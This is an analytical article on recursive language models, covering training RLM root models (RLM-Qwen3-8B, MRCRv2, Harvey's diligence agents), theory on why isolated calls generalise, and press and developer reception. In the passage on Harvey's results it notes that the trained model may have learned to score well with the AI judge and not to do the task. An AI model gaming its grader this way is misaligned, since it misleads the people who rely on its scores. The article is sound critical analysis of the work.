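GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder acted as the root model with only a system prompt to guide them, and some of their mistakes look like the result of not being trained for the role. For example, they misused the answer tags, and Qwen3-Coder made hundreds of sub-calls for a simple comparison. Researchers have since trained several models for the role, most of them small.

### Why only the root model needs training

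An RLM run can include thousands of model calls, so training on all of them would be slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues trained only the root model. Sub-calls are ordinary requests, which general-purpose models have already had plenty of training on. They have had much less training in exploring an unseen text through code and deciding when a sub-call would be useful. The root model's part of the run also stays fairly short however long the input is, so training a small model on it is practical.

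The legal AI company Harvey later found evidence for this choice. Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence* describes an RLM that reads the files of a company up for sale and writes a memo on the risks for the buyer. An AI judge marks the memo against hundreds of pass-or-fail criteria. Harvey paired four root models with three sub-call models on 30 sets of files. The average gap between the best and worst models was about 38 percentage points for root models and about 8 for sub-call models. Yet the root model handled very little of the text. When Claude Opus 5 was the root model, it accounted for 3.8% of the tokens read and 1.1% of the tokens written.

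The sub-call models all came from the Qwen family, so they may have differed less in ability than the root models did. That could explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it.

### How RLM-Qwen3-8B was made

The MIT team's first trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It learned by distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one, here the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. The steps were:

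1. Qwen3-Coder acted as the root model on 750 English tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark of long documents, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. This produced 2,250 runs, or three per task.
2. The researchers discarded every run that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072.
3. They split the runs into turns. Each turn became a training example, with the history so far as the input and the root model's next message as the output to imitate.
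4. They removed turns whose history was too long for Qwen3-8B, using 100,000 characters as a rough limit.
5. A script repaired common mistakes in the answer tags.
6. Qwen3-8B trained on the examples for 300 steps, with 64 examples per step. This took 48 H100 hours, equivalent to six hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The repairs mattered because a model trained to imitate a teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes. For example, Qwen3-Coder often put a variable's name inside `FINAL`, which makes the scaffold return the name instead of the variable's contents. Zhang and colleagues report that fixing such mistakes made the trained model much better. The filter in step 2 was looser and kept low-scoring runs unless they scored zero.

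### What the training improved

The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on the four main tests, with the average cost per question in brackets. An asterisk means that some or all inputs exceeded the context window.

| Model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 4.0* | 0.0* | 0.0* | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B as an RLM, untrained | 26.0 ($0.04) | 2.0 ($0.03) | 24.0 ($0.19) | 4.3 ($0.05) |
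| RLM-Qwen3-8B | 32.0 ($0.02) | 14.0 ($0.01) | 32.0 ($0.04) | 5.2 ($0.02) |

Zhang and colleagues put the gain from training at 28.3%. The abstract of the paper's second version calls this an average, but it is the median of four relative gains:

- CodeQA: 32.0 / 26.0 = 1.23
- BrowseComp-Plus: 14.0 / 2.0 = 7.00
- OOLONG: 32.0 / 24.0 = 1.33
- OOLONG-Pairs: 5.2 / 4.3 = 1.21

The median gain is 28%, based on the average of the two middle ratios, 1.23 and 1.33. The mean gain would be 169%, almost entirely because of BrowseComp-Plus. In percentage points, the gains are 6, 12, 8 and 0.9.

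Only the improvement on BrowseComp-Plus, from 3 correct answers out of 150 to 21, is too large to be luck. On CodeQA, the trained model answered three more questions correctly out of 50, and its score of 32% isn't clearly better than the 25% it would get by guessing. But the trained model was cheaper on every test and more than three times as fast, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes.

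The abstract also says that RLM-Qwen3-8B approaches the quality of plain GPT-5 on three tasks. This is a weak standard, since plain GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the documents didn't fit in its context window. On OOLONG, where the text did fit, GPT-5 scored 44 and RLM-Qwen3-8B scored 32. Comparing the small model with its teacher, Qwen3-Coder, is more useful. Qwen3-Coder scored far higher as an RLM on all four tests, so the small model had learned only part of the teacher's skill.

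It is also unclear what the model learned, since the gain may come partly from better planning and partly from just using the tags correctly. Testing the untrained model in a scaffold that tolerates misused tags would have helped separate the two.

### Reinforcement learning on MRCRv2

Distillation needs a stronger model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the ones that scored well. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has half the parameters of Qwen3-8B. They used MRCRv2, a synthetic test in which the model must count and reproduce particular passages, called "needles", from a long text. Ordinary software can check the answers, so training doesn't need human graders.

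| Setting | Training | Test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input length in tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 512,000 to 1 million |
| Number of needles | 2 | 8 |

Training ran for 150 steps, and the researchers tested the model every 50. Each attempt could take up to 20 turns, with at most 4,096 output tokens per turn. The model's score on the long texts rose even though it was trained only on short ones.

A later article, *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026), reports what seems to be a similar experiment, in which the same small model went from solving almost none of the million-token tasks to solving all of them. This may have been a different run, because the article describes even easier training, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and a single needle.

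Zhang and colleagues compare the small trained model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much larger and can read a million tokens directly. The small model, however, had practiced this kind of task and could use code, whereas Gemini had to find and copy the passages from its context window.

MRCRv2 also suits an RLM unusually well. Once a model can write code that collects the matching passages in a list and returns the right one, the same program should work on a text of any length. OOLONG is harder to solve this way because a model has to interpret every line. The MRCRv2 result is good evidence that a small model can learn a program that scales, but not much evidence of how it would handle tasks that need thousands of judgments.

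### Prime Intellect's tests of untrained models

Zhang and colleagues ran both training experiments with software from Prime Intellect, which had been advocating training RLMs since 1 January 2026. Prime Intellect believes that reinforcement learning can teach models to manage their own context on tasks lasting weeks or months. Its first experiments used only untrained models, to see where they used the scaffold poorly.

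The team compared a plain model with its usual tools, an RLM, and an RLM with tips on how to approach the task. The tasks were web research, math with Python, OOLONG, and copying text exactly. The root model received at most 8,192 characters of output per turn, and only sub-calls could use tools such as web search. A single web page can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so these limits kept a lot of text out of the root model's context window.

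On OOLONG's Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, GPT-5-mini still scored much higher as an RLM than by itself at about 1.5 million characters (300,000 to 400,000 tokens), but neither version scored anything beyond that length. GLM-4.6 scored zero by itself, but as an RLM it earned some points on inputs of up to about 1.75 million characters.

The copying test produced the clearest sign that models lacked practice. The texts were about 500 characters long and included ordinary words, tables and JSON. An RLM could save a draft in a variable, print it and correct the errors. As an RLM, GPT-5-mini improved on every type of text except lists of random codes. INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect's model, got worse on every type without tips and better on every type with them. A few lines of advice can't have given it a new ability, so it must already have been able to use the scaffold well.

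The RLM's lower scores in math are harder to explain, because it could have worked the same way as the plain model. Prime Intellect suspects that models are too used to the standard Python setup, and expects training to close the gap. The team also told GPT-5-mini to use sub-calls for its reasoning and allowed up to 600 seconds per block of code, but it still made few sub-calls and its scores fell further. Prime Intellect acknowledges that math might not benefit from being divided among several calls. Tests on models not trained to work as RLMs can't settle that, since a lack of training and an unsuitable method would both lead to low scores.

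### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

In their April 2026 article, Zhang, Li and Khattab point out that the best current models outperform even very good students on the hardest exams but struggle with long, repetitive tasks that people find easy. They hypothesize that much of this difficulty comes from developers using individual model calls badly rather than from the models being too weak, and that the next big improvement will come from models that manage such calls themselves.

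Neural networks are reliable on inputs that resemble their training data and much less so on others. A million-token task may be unlike anything in that data, but its parts can still resemble it. A system that gives each model call one such part could therefore solve the whole task. The model must also be able to divide up the task.

Developers usually decide how to divide the work themselves. They build a scaffold for one kind of job, and it often stops working well when the model or the job changes. Zhang and colleagues would let the model choose the divisions. This requires a scaffold that allows a wide enough range of them, such as a loop over any number of pieces instead of a few handwritten requests, and a model trained to choose good ones. They think this would be much cheaper than training ever larger models, because current models probably already produce the right divisions some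 of the time.

The MRCRv2 result is their main example. Harvey's work with GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open model, supports the same idea on a more realistic task. As a root model, GLM-5.2 sometimes organized a thorough review and at other times gave up early, delegated too little or left its sub-calls' findings out of the memo. Harvey fine-tuned the model on its own successful runs. On 20 new sets of files, the share of criteria it met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%. It also learned to make more sub-calls for larger collections, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.17 to 0.84. No stronger model or legal expert had provided examples, so GLM-5.2 must already have been capable of this behavior.

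As a general claim, though, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because whenever a model fails, someone can say that a model that managed its sub-calls better would have succeeded. The hypothesis is easier to test on a particular task, where researchers can check whether the sub-calls do their parts correctly. If they do and the final answer is still wrong, the model managed them badly. If a sub-call misreads a contract or mislabels a question, a better plan may limit the effect of the error, but the model is still too weak for that part of the task.

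### Making unfamiliar tasks look familiar

In a July 2026 post, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab argue that a good scaffold, or harness, keeps every call "locally in-distribution", meaning similar to what the model saw in training, even when the whole task is new.

An RLM can do this by hiding the details of a task from its root model. The software developer shashikant86 explains in *RLM Code* that when the input and the sub-calls' replies are kept in variables, the root model might see only that its code ran, how many calls it made and how long the output was. Counting spam messages then looks almost the same to the root model as counting questions about places, because both require splitting a list, labeling the pieces and adding up the labels. Zhang and Khattab say that such tasks belong to the same equivalence class, so a strategy learned on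 one should work on the others.

In the researchers' experiments, RLMs trained only on short tasks solved new ones 8 to 32 times as long and transferred to other subjects far better than directly fine-tuned models (The Innermost Loop, *Welcome to July 21, 2026*, 2026). Ben Burtenshaw reproduced some of this with Qwen3-4B. He trained the model on 32,000-token lists from TREC, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The skill carried over to TREC lists of 256,000 tokens and to 128,000-token lists of messages to check for spam (Hurley, *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, 2026).

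The scaffold doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to split its input. On a short task, the root model can pass the whole text to one sub-call and still get a good score. Training then rewards a shortcut that fails when the text is too long for one call. To prevent this, developers can add a hint to split the input into independent pieces. The model then works out less on its own, but it still chooses the pieces.

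### Could a model transfer the wrong strategy?

If different tasks look alike to the root model, it might also use a strategy on a task where that strategy doesn't work. Hurley tested this with two questions about the same emails: how many emails meet a condition, such as containing a link, and how many different people sent emails. Suppose the first half of the input has emails from Alice and Bob, and the second half from Alice, Bob and Carol. Adding the counts from the two halves gives the right number of emails, since each email appears only once, but it gives 2 + 3 = 5 senders when there are only three.

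Hurley used a public RLM adapter for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. This one worked as intended on short OOLONG counting tasks, raising the score from 0.219 to 0.469. If it had also taught the model to add up counts from each chunk without checking for duplicates, it should have helped less with counting people than with counting emails.

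The model with the adapter got every answer wrong on the first version of the test, which was too hard for it. In the revised version, Hurley ran 13 pairs of questions twice, changing only the random seed. The adapter's effect on counting people was 8 percentage points worse than its effect on counting emails in one run and 46 points worse in the other. Most of the 46-point gap came from better email counts rather than worse counts of people. The model double-counted senders twice in the first run and once in the second, both with and without the adapter.

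The test therefore provides no evidence of harmful transfer, but it doesn't rule it out. The prediction depends on the root model behaving nearly the same way on both tasks, and Hurley never measured whether it did. The question matters for anyone who uses a trained RLM, because many real "how many" questions involve removing duplicates.

### Why seeing less can help a model learn

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang and colleagues study a reason isolated calls might improve learning. They train networks on the same computations, written either as one long chain of thought or with the calls and returns of their earlier theory, which show the network only the current sub-problem.

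The first part of their theory finds little benefit from recursion when the test problems resemble the training problems. Suppose that describing the correct rule takes k bits and that a learner picks the simplest rule that fits m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on similar problems is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / m

For a chain of thought, k becomes Ck + C₀, where C and C₀ are constants. The increase is small because a slightly larger network can work out which part of the full text belongs to the current sub-problem. If k is 1,000 bits and δ is 5%, about 70,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of 1%. If C is 2 and C₀ is negligible, a chain of thought needs about 139,000 examples for the same guarantee.

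The preference for simple rules can lead to wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. Suppose a network has to recognize strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training data includes only strings of up to four characters. Of these, only 01 and 0011 are correct. A rule that lists those two strings fits the data and may be simpler than the real rule, but it rejects 000111.

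A network that sees its entire chain of thought can learn many more such shortcuts. If the final answer always appeared somewhere earlier, for example, the network might learn to copy it. Yang and colleagues prove that if the network learns a rule shorter than any that uses only the sub-problem, it must get at least one familiar sub-problem wrong when the surrounding text is missing. Otherwise, the rule would itself work using only the sub-problem, so it couldn't be shorter than every rule that does.

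The experiments used six-layer networks trained to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The training examples took up to 595 tokens to work out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on longer examples.

| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
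|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Both networks were almost perfect on problems within the range of lengths used in training. On the longest problems, the chain-of-thought network scored 10%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The recursive network also did worse on those problems, because some of its sub-problems were longer than any in training.

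In another experiment, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training but not in the test. In the test, the chain-of-thought network gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time, while the recursive network was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such shortcuts, the chain-of-thought network scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive network between 86.0% and 99.7%.

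This supports Zhang and Khattab's view that hiding irrelevant text helps a model apply what it learned to new tasks. But these are tiny networks doing arithmetic, and their training examples already showed how to divide each problem correctly, whereas an RLM's root model has to work that out for itself. The theory also guarantees correct answers only for sub-problems that appeared in training, and it assumes that the hidden text doesn't matter. That assumption fails if, for example, a sub-call reads one clause of a contract without the definitions it needs from another page.

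### Have any large models been trained as RLMs?

Some fairly large models have been trained to act as an RLM's root, but no leading AI lab has announced a flagship model trained this way. The labs publish few details of their training, so some may have done something similar privately.

Harvey's largest completed experiment, run with the AI infrastructure company Baseten, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters. Each artificial collection of company files contained up to 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens. The reward was the share of the judge's criteria that the final memo met. A smaller Qwen model handled the sub-calls and didn't change during training.

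After 40 training steps, the model's score on 50 new collections had risen from 29.9% to 63.0%. It made 64% more sub-calls, and the share of each collection that it or its sub-calls read rose from 62% to 96%, although coverage wasn't part of the reward. It also learned to write the memo in sections while reviewing the sub-calls' findings, instead of all at once at the end. The sub-calls made training slow. A single attempt could take an hour or more, and the average training step grew from 48 to 74 minutes as the model made more of them.

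The scaffold made a bigger difference than the training. Seven untrained models averaged 23.3% when they searched and read the files with ordinary tools, and 62.4% as RLMs. Training thus brought the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model up to about the level of a typical untrained model in the same scaffold. Claude Code, running on Opus 5, scored only 24.6%. It had received very brief instructions, stopped reading early, and never launched sub-agents, though it could. Better instructions might have considerably narrowed its gap with the RLMs.

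These results come from a company that sells legal AI and designed the benchmark. It used the same kind of AI scoring for the training reward and the final test, so the model may partly have learned how to get high scores from the AI judge. The model was also trained on the task it was tested on. RLM-Qwen3-8B's gains were smaller, but they came on tests it wasn't trained on, which makes them better evidence of a general skill.

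Harvey has also started training GLM-5.3, a larger open model, in the same way. Over the first 20 steps, its average score rose from about 51% to 59%, but this was on the training tasks, not new ones. The sub-calls in these experiments are plain model calls. When Harvey instead let an untrained Qwen model's sub-calls write code and delegate further, the score fell on ten of 14 collections, and in four of those the model never produced a memo. Nobody yet knows whether training can make deeper delegation useful for this kind of work.

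## How the press, developers and researchers received the work

The first public reaction was sceptical. When the blog post appeared on the discussion site Hacker News in October 2025, several commenters objected that agents could already call other agents. Most of the press coverage came in January 2026, after Zhang, Kraska and Khattab posted the full paper on 31 December 2025.

In an article on 1 January, Prime Intellect called RLMs "the paradigm of 2026" and said they were now "a major focus of our research". The company has a commercial interest in the method because it sells computing services for training models and running their code. But the article also included tests in which its RLM did worse than a plain model, which the company attributed to lack of training.

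### The January reports

VentureBeat published the most detailed early report, which includes comments from Zhang but quotes nobody outside the MIT team. Zhang argued that longer context windows need exponentially more training data, and warned that developers would probably have to build their own guardrails to control an RLM's behavior.

VentureBeat reported the paper's benchmark scores correctly but made a mistake about cost. It said the RLM was up to three times cheaper than compaction on BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5, the RLM cost more on that benchmark, at $0.99 per question against $0.57 for compaction. The paper's figure of three times comes from a comparison that excludes BrowseComp-Plus.

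VentureBeat also highlighted the rise from 24% to 62% on CodeQA without mentioning that compaction scored 58%. It described the RLM's performance as holding steady as inputs grow, but performance declines, though more slowly than the plain model's.

InfoQ's *MIT's Recursive Language Models Improve Performance on Long-Context Tasks* (2026) is shorter and gives no benchmark scores. It quotes the paper and a post on X in which Zhang called the method "bitter-lesson-pilled", a reference to an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat ones that rely on human expertise. InfoQ makes an important error in describing context rot as especially visible in needle-in-a-haystack tests, which are the tests that the newest models pass most easily.

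On 26 January, TechTalks presented RLMs as a framework for "infinite context". It explained the loop accurately but gave as examples of suitable models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3, neither of which the MIT team had tested as an RLM. It also predicted that small open models would struggle without special training. The paper's second version, released two days later, supported this prediction by showing that a small model did better as an RLM after training.

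eWeek's *MIT Just Solved AI’s Memory Problem (And It’s Brilliantly Simple)* had the boldest headline. An RLM doesn't by itself give a model any memory from one question to the next, and with GPT-5 it scored only 56 out of 100 on OOLONG, so "solved" is hard to defend. eWeek attributed the comparable cost to processing only the relevant parts of the text. That explains the cheap searches, but on OOLONG nearly every line is relevant, and the RLM cost three times as much as a plain call.

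The law firm CMS published *How AI uses recursion to conquer long-context prompts* (2026) on the same day as the TechTalks article. Its examples of long inputs included huge legal documents and medical images, neither of which appeared in the MIT benchmarks.

### The Batch and Scientific American

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch summarized the research in *Context As An External Variable*. The article describes the method well, but some of its comparisons are misleading. On OOLONG-Pairs, it compares GPT-5's 58% as an RLM with about 0.3% for retrieval and summary agents, but those agents ran on Qwen3-Coder. With GPT-5, the agent listed as retrieval scored 24.7%, so the RLM led it by about 33 points instead of nearly 58.

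The Batch also reports that RLM-Qwen3-8B scored 14% on BrowseComp-Plus and plain Qwen3-8B scored 0%, without explaining that the MIT team had trained the first model to work as an RLM. Without that training, the same model scored 2% as an RLM. A reader would naturally credit the scaffold with all 14 points, although 12 of them came only after training. The newsletter also gives GPT-5's context window as 400,000 tokens, while the paper uses the input limit of 272,000.

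Scientific American included Zhang in its mid-2026 list "The Young American Scientists". Zhang told the magazine that he was turning RLMs from a proof of concept into trained systems and exploring whether small models could rival much larger ones this way. He expected new models to start having an effect within a year. The profile misdates the October 2025 blog post to 2024.

To explain an RLM to general readers, the profile compares it to ChatGPT opening more ChatGPT windows and giving each one a task. It doesn't mention code or the stored input, so an RLM sounds like any agent that calls other agents, which is the objection commenters had raised on Hacker News. The profile also leaves out Kraska and Khattab.

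### Claims that spread

The phrase "infinite context" has some basis in the researchers' own wording. The official library's page, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, refers to "near-infinite length contexts", and the paper refers to "arbitrarily long prompts". Storing a long input is easy, but on information-dense tasks the cost and running time of processing it still grow with its length.

The forum post *Recursive Language Models in ADK*, which introduces a version of the method for Google's agent software, says the paper "proved" that RLMs scale to more than 10 million tokens and perform well on information-dense tasks. Each claim is defensible on its own, but no experiment in the paper tested both at once. The 10-million-token figure comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer depends on a handful of documents. On the information-dense tests, the longest inputs had about 1 million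 tokens.

InfoQ and eWeek both reported that RLMs handle inputs 100 times as long as a model's context window. They got this figure from the paper's abstract, which said "up to two orders of magnitude" until the MIT team toned down the claim in May. Runkle still wrote "two orders of magnitude" in her LangChain article of 1 July.

The newsletter Agentailor went further, arguing in *Recursive Language Models and the End of the Context Window* that the window's size "was never the real constraint". But it clearly was the constraint for plain GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, and RLMs still depend on context windows for sub-calls and the root model's history.

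Zhang told VentureBeat that RLMs "work in tandem with standard retrieval methods like RAG". They do not make retrieval obsolete, and the root model often begins with a keyword search, which is a simple form of retrieval.

The most common mistake concerns the word "recursive". In the experiments that InfoQ and The Batch covered, the sub-calls went to plain models, but InfoQ wrote that the code makes "another RLM call", and The Batch wrote that the model invokes "new instances of itself". VentureBeat and TechTalks correctly described a strong root model and a cheaper worker. The mistake is understandable, since the paper's abstract says the model can "recursively call itself".

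### Enthusiasts and sceptics

The most useful commentary came from people who had tried the method. In February, Drew Breunig wrote in *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* that he had used DSPy's version of RLMs on log files of more than 400 megabytes "with no issues". At four characters per token, that is about 100 million tokens, far more than in any of the MIT tests. He doesn't report how often the answers were right, so this is evidence that the software can handle such files, but not much evidence that it is accurate.

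Breunig described several drawbacks. His question about celebrities in image requests took over a dozen model calls and several minutes, even on a fast service. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost track of its progress and ran out of turns. He thought RLMs probably weren't worth the trouble for short inputs, and pointed out that false information in the stored text could still mislead the model.

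He was most excited about using RLMs to design other agents. When a model attempts the same kind of task several times, it tends to repeat the same steps. A developer can build the steps that work into an ordinary agent, which should be faster and more reliable. The RLM is then a way to find a good procedure, and perhaps not what the developer runs every day. This approach would suit a company that asks the same question about new files each week, but it wouldn't help much if every question needed a different plan.

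Breunig also compared RLMs to chain-of-thought prompting. That technique began as a simple instruction to "think step by step" and became much more powerful once developers trained models to reason that way. The analogy is a good reason not to judge RLMs only by models that haven't been trained to use them. But RLMs may not improve as much, and Breunig doubted that any amount of training would make an 8-billion-parameter model reason as well as the leading ones.

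Elvis Saravia of the training company DAIR.AI, also writing in February, responded to the complaint that an RLM is just a coding agent or a search tool "with extra steps". He gave the same answer as the MIT team, that an RLM makes its sub-calls from inside the code. He also cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had independently argued that coding agents succeed because they combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

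Saravia oversold one result, though. He was impressed that a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, could compete with GPT-5 and credited "a scaffold change alone", but the model had been specially trained, as his article explains elsewhere.

The sharpest criticism appeared in a reply to the Google forum post. The commenter called RLMs a "promising but hyped architecture" and made several objections:

- The team had designed OOLONG-Pairs itself, and a score of 23 out of 100 wasn't compelling.
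- Nobody had tested Claude Code or Gemini CLI on it, which looked "suspicious".
- Costs could explode as agents called more agents.
- Nested calls running in parallel would be very hard to debug.

The first objection is partly right. OOLONG-Pairs does suit RLMs, but the score of 23 was Qwen3-Coder's, and GPT-5 scored 58. The commenter preferred benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, whose questions are too short to test whether a method helps with long inputs.

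The missing comparison was a real omission, and the forum poster had wanted to see it too. When the MIT team supplied part of it in May, Claude Code did badly on OOLONG-Pairs, which doesn't fit the suspicion that the researchers were hiding a bad result. But with GPT-5, OpenCode roughly matched the RLM on the other tests, so the commenter was right to press for the comparison. The worry about cost also proved reasonable.

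Another commenter in the thread insisted that the architecture "absolutely works", citing a homemade memory system for coding agents that saved notes in a database and retrieved them by keyword and by meaning. That sounds more like retrieval than an RLM. As the name became popular, people applied it to quite different systems, so a success story counts as evidence only if it describes the system.

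### How researchers responded

Researchers mostly responded with their own experiments. Within months, a team at Apple had reproduced the main scores and concluded that recursion wasn't the main reason for them, and a team at Duke had found that OpenAI's Codex did better. By September, the RLM was one of many competing methods. Other researchers used it as one baseline among several, as Shao and colleagues did that month for their models that edit their own context.

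The MIT team's claims meanwhile became broader. The original blog post and paper were about long inputs, but the "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis that Zhang, Li and Khattab proposed in April was about language models in general. In July, Zhang and Khattab criticized the "brute-force paradigm" of training models on ever more environments and ever longer tasks. These ideas have much less evidence than the original one, but some developers adopted them. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, a 2026 industry conference, a speaker named Weitekamp used the "mismanaged geniuses" label to argue that agents need better ways to specify and verify their work.

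According to Saravia, Zhang also predicted that most agent scaffolds would come to resemble RLMs. The prediction has held up fairly well. By summer 2026, both Claude Code and LangChain's software could launch sub-agents from code. Their developers had other reasons to build such a feature, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they copied RLMs. Runkle does say the MIT paper motivated LangChain's version.

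### Packages and frameworks

Developers can install the MIT team's own library as the package `rlms`. It reached version 0.1.3 in June 2026 and works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as models on the user's own machine. It also includes software for training RLMs. The code had 2,717 stars on GitHub by April, according to the tracking site SourcePulse. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest in the software, not how many people run it.

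DSPy has a built-in RLM module, which its documentation still marks as experimental. Khattab created DSPy, so the module isn't quite an outside endorsement. It is more restrictive than the official library. It runs code in a sandbox by default, allows 20 turns and 50 sub-calls, and shows the root model at most 10,000 characters of output at a time. If the turns run out, it tries one last time to extract an answer from the history.

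An OOLONG list of 3,182 questions takes 32 sub-calls in batches of 100, which is within the module's default limit. In batches of 30, the size Qwen3-Coder chose in one of the MIT runs, it would take 107, so a user would have to raise the limit or use larger batches, which risk more labeling errors.

The MIT team assumed the input was one long string, but a company's documents usually sit in shared drives that are too big to load into memory. The version for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) instead gives the model references to files and loads each one only when the code needs it. It also runs sub-calls in parallel and shows their progress on screen. One of the more sceptical commenters considered the file loading the ADK version's most practical contribution.

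LangChain added support for RLMs to its Deep Agents framework in July. Runkle says this version isn't quite an RLM, partly because its code launches sub-agents with their own tools instead of making plain model calls. She suggests "recursive agents" as a more precise name.

Runkle also tested the feature on OOLONG questions about news headlines. With the code session, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.67 at 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, it rose from 0.44 to 0.79, but the code session cost more and took longer. The larger gain amounts to about seven more correct answers out of only 19 questions, and Runkle calls the test a proof of concept. At the longer length, the ordinary agent often gave up and replied that it couldn't compute the result, so part of the gain may come from getting the model to try.

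Smaller projects have followed. Trampoline AI built *predict-rlm* on DSPy and advertises "production-grade" RLMs, though its description wrongly places the paper's authors at Stanford. Lumelsky (2026) published a minimal version in March and pointed out that Anthropic's web search already has Claude write code to filter results before reading them. Lumelsky's description of the product doesn't mention sub-calls, the other half of the RLM idea.

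### Use in production

There is much less public evidence of RLMs doing regular work for customers. The official library's page mentions "many amazing demos and production-ready use cases", but software can be production-ready without having gone into service. The same page warns against using the library's default setup in production. Breunig wrote in February that he had seen teams use RLMs on massive codebases and datasets, but he didn't name the teams or give results.

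In *Running Recursive Language Models in production*, an engineer at Etiya, which makes software for telecom operators, describes spending several weeks connecting the MIT library to the coding agent OpenCode. The engineer found the library clean but wrote that neither it nor the paper prepares developers to use it with a real coding agent.

One problem was that OpenCode requires a model to request tools in a fixed format, whereas an RLM's root model writes Python for its own session. The developers added a mode setting to reconcile the two. VentureBeat's description of the method as a "drop-in replacement" is therefore too optimistic for agents, whose software needs tool requests, even though an RLM may look like an ordinary model from outside. The description may be fair for a program that only sends a document and a question.

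ZenML, which sells software for running AI systems, lists other problems that come up when a company processes documents in bulk. If three pieces out of 500 documents fail, the company has to find out which ones and why. It also has to track the cost of each piece and avoid paying again for text that hasn't changed. ZenML has a commercial interest in raising these problems, but they are ordinary for any system that makes thousands of model calls, and a research library doesn't necessarily solve them.

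The extent of production use by late 2026 depends on what counts as an RLM. If launching sub-agents from code is enough, the central idea is already in commercial use, since Claude Code's workflows do this in a widely available product. The public record of the full MIT design consists mainly of software packages, experiments and a few accounts like Etiya's. Companies may be using it privately, but none of these sources gives figures for customers served or for accuracy in daily work.
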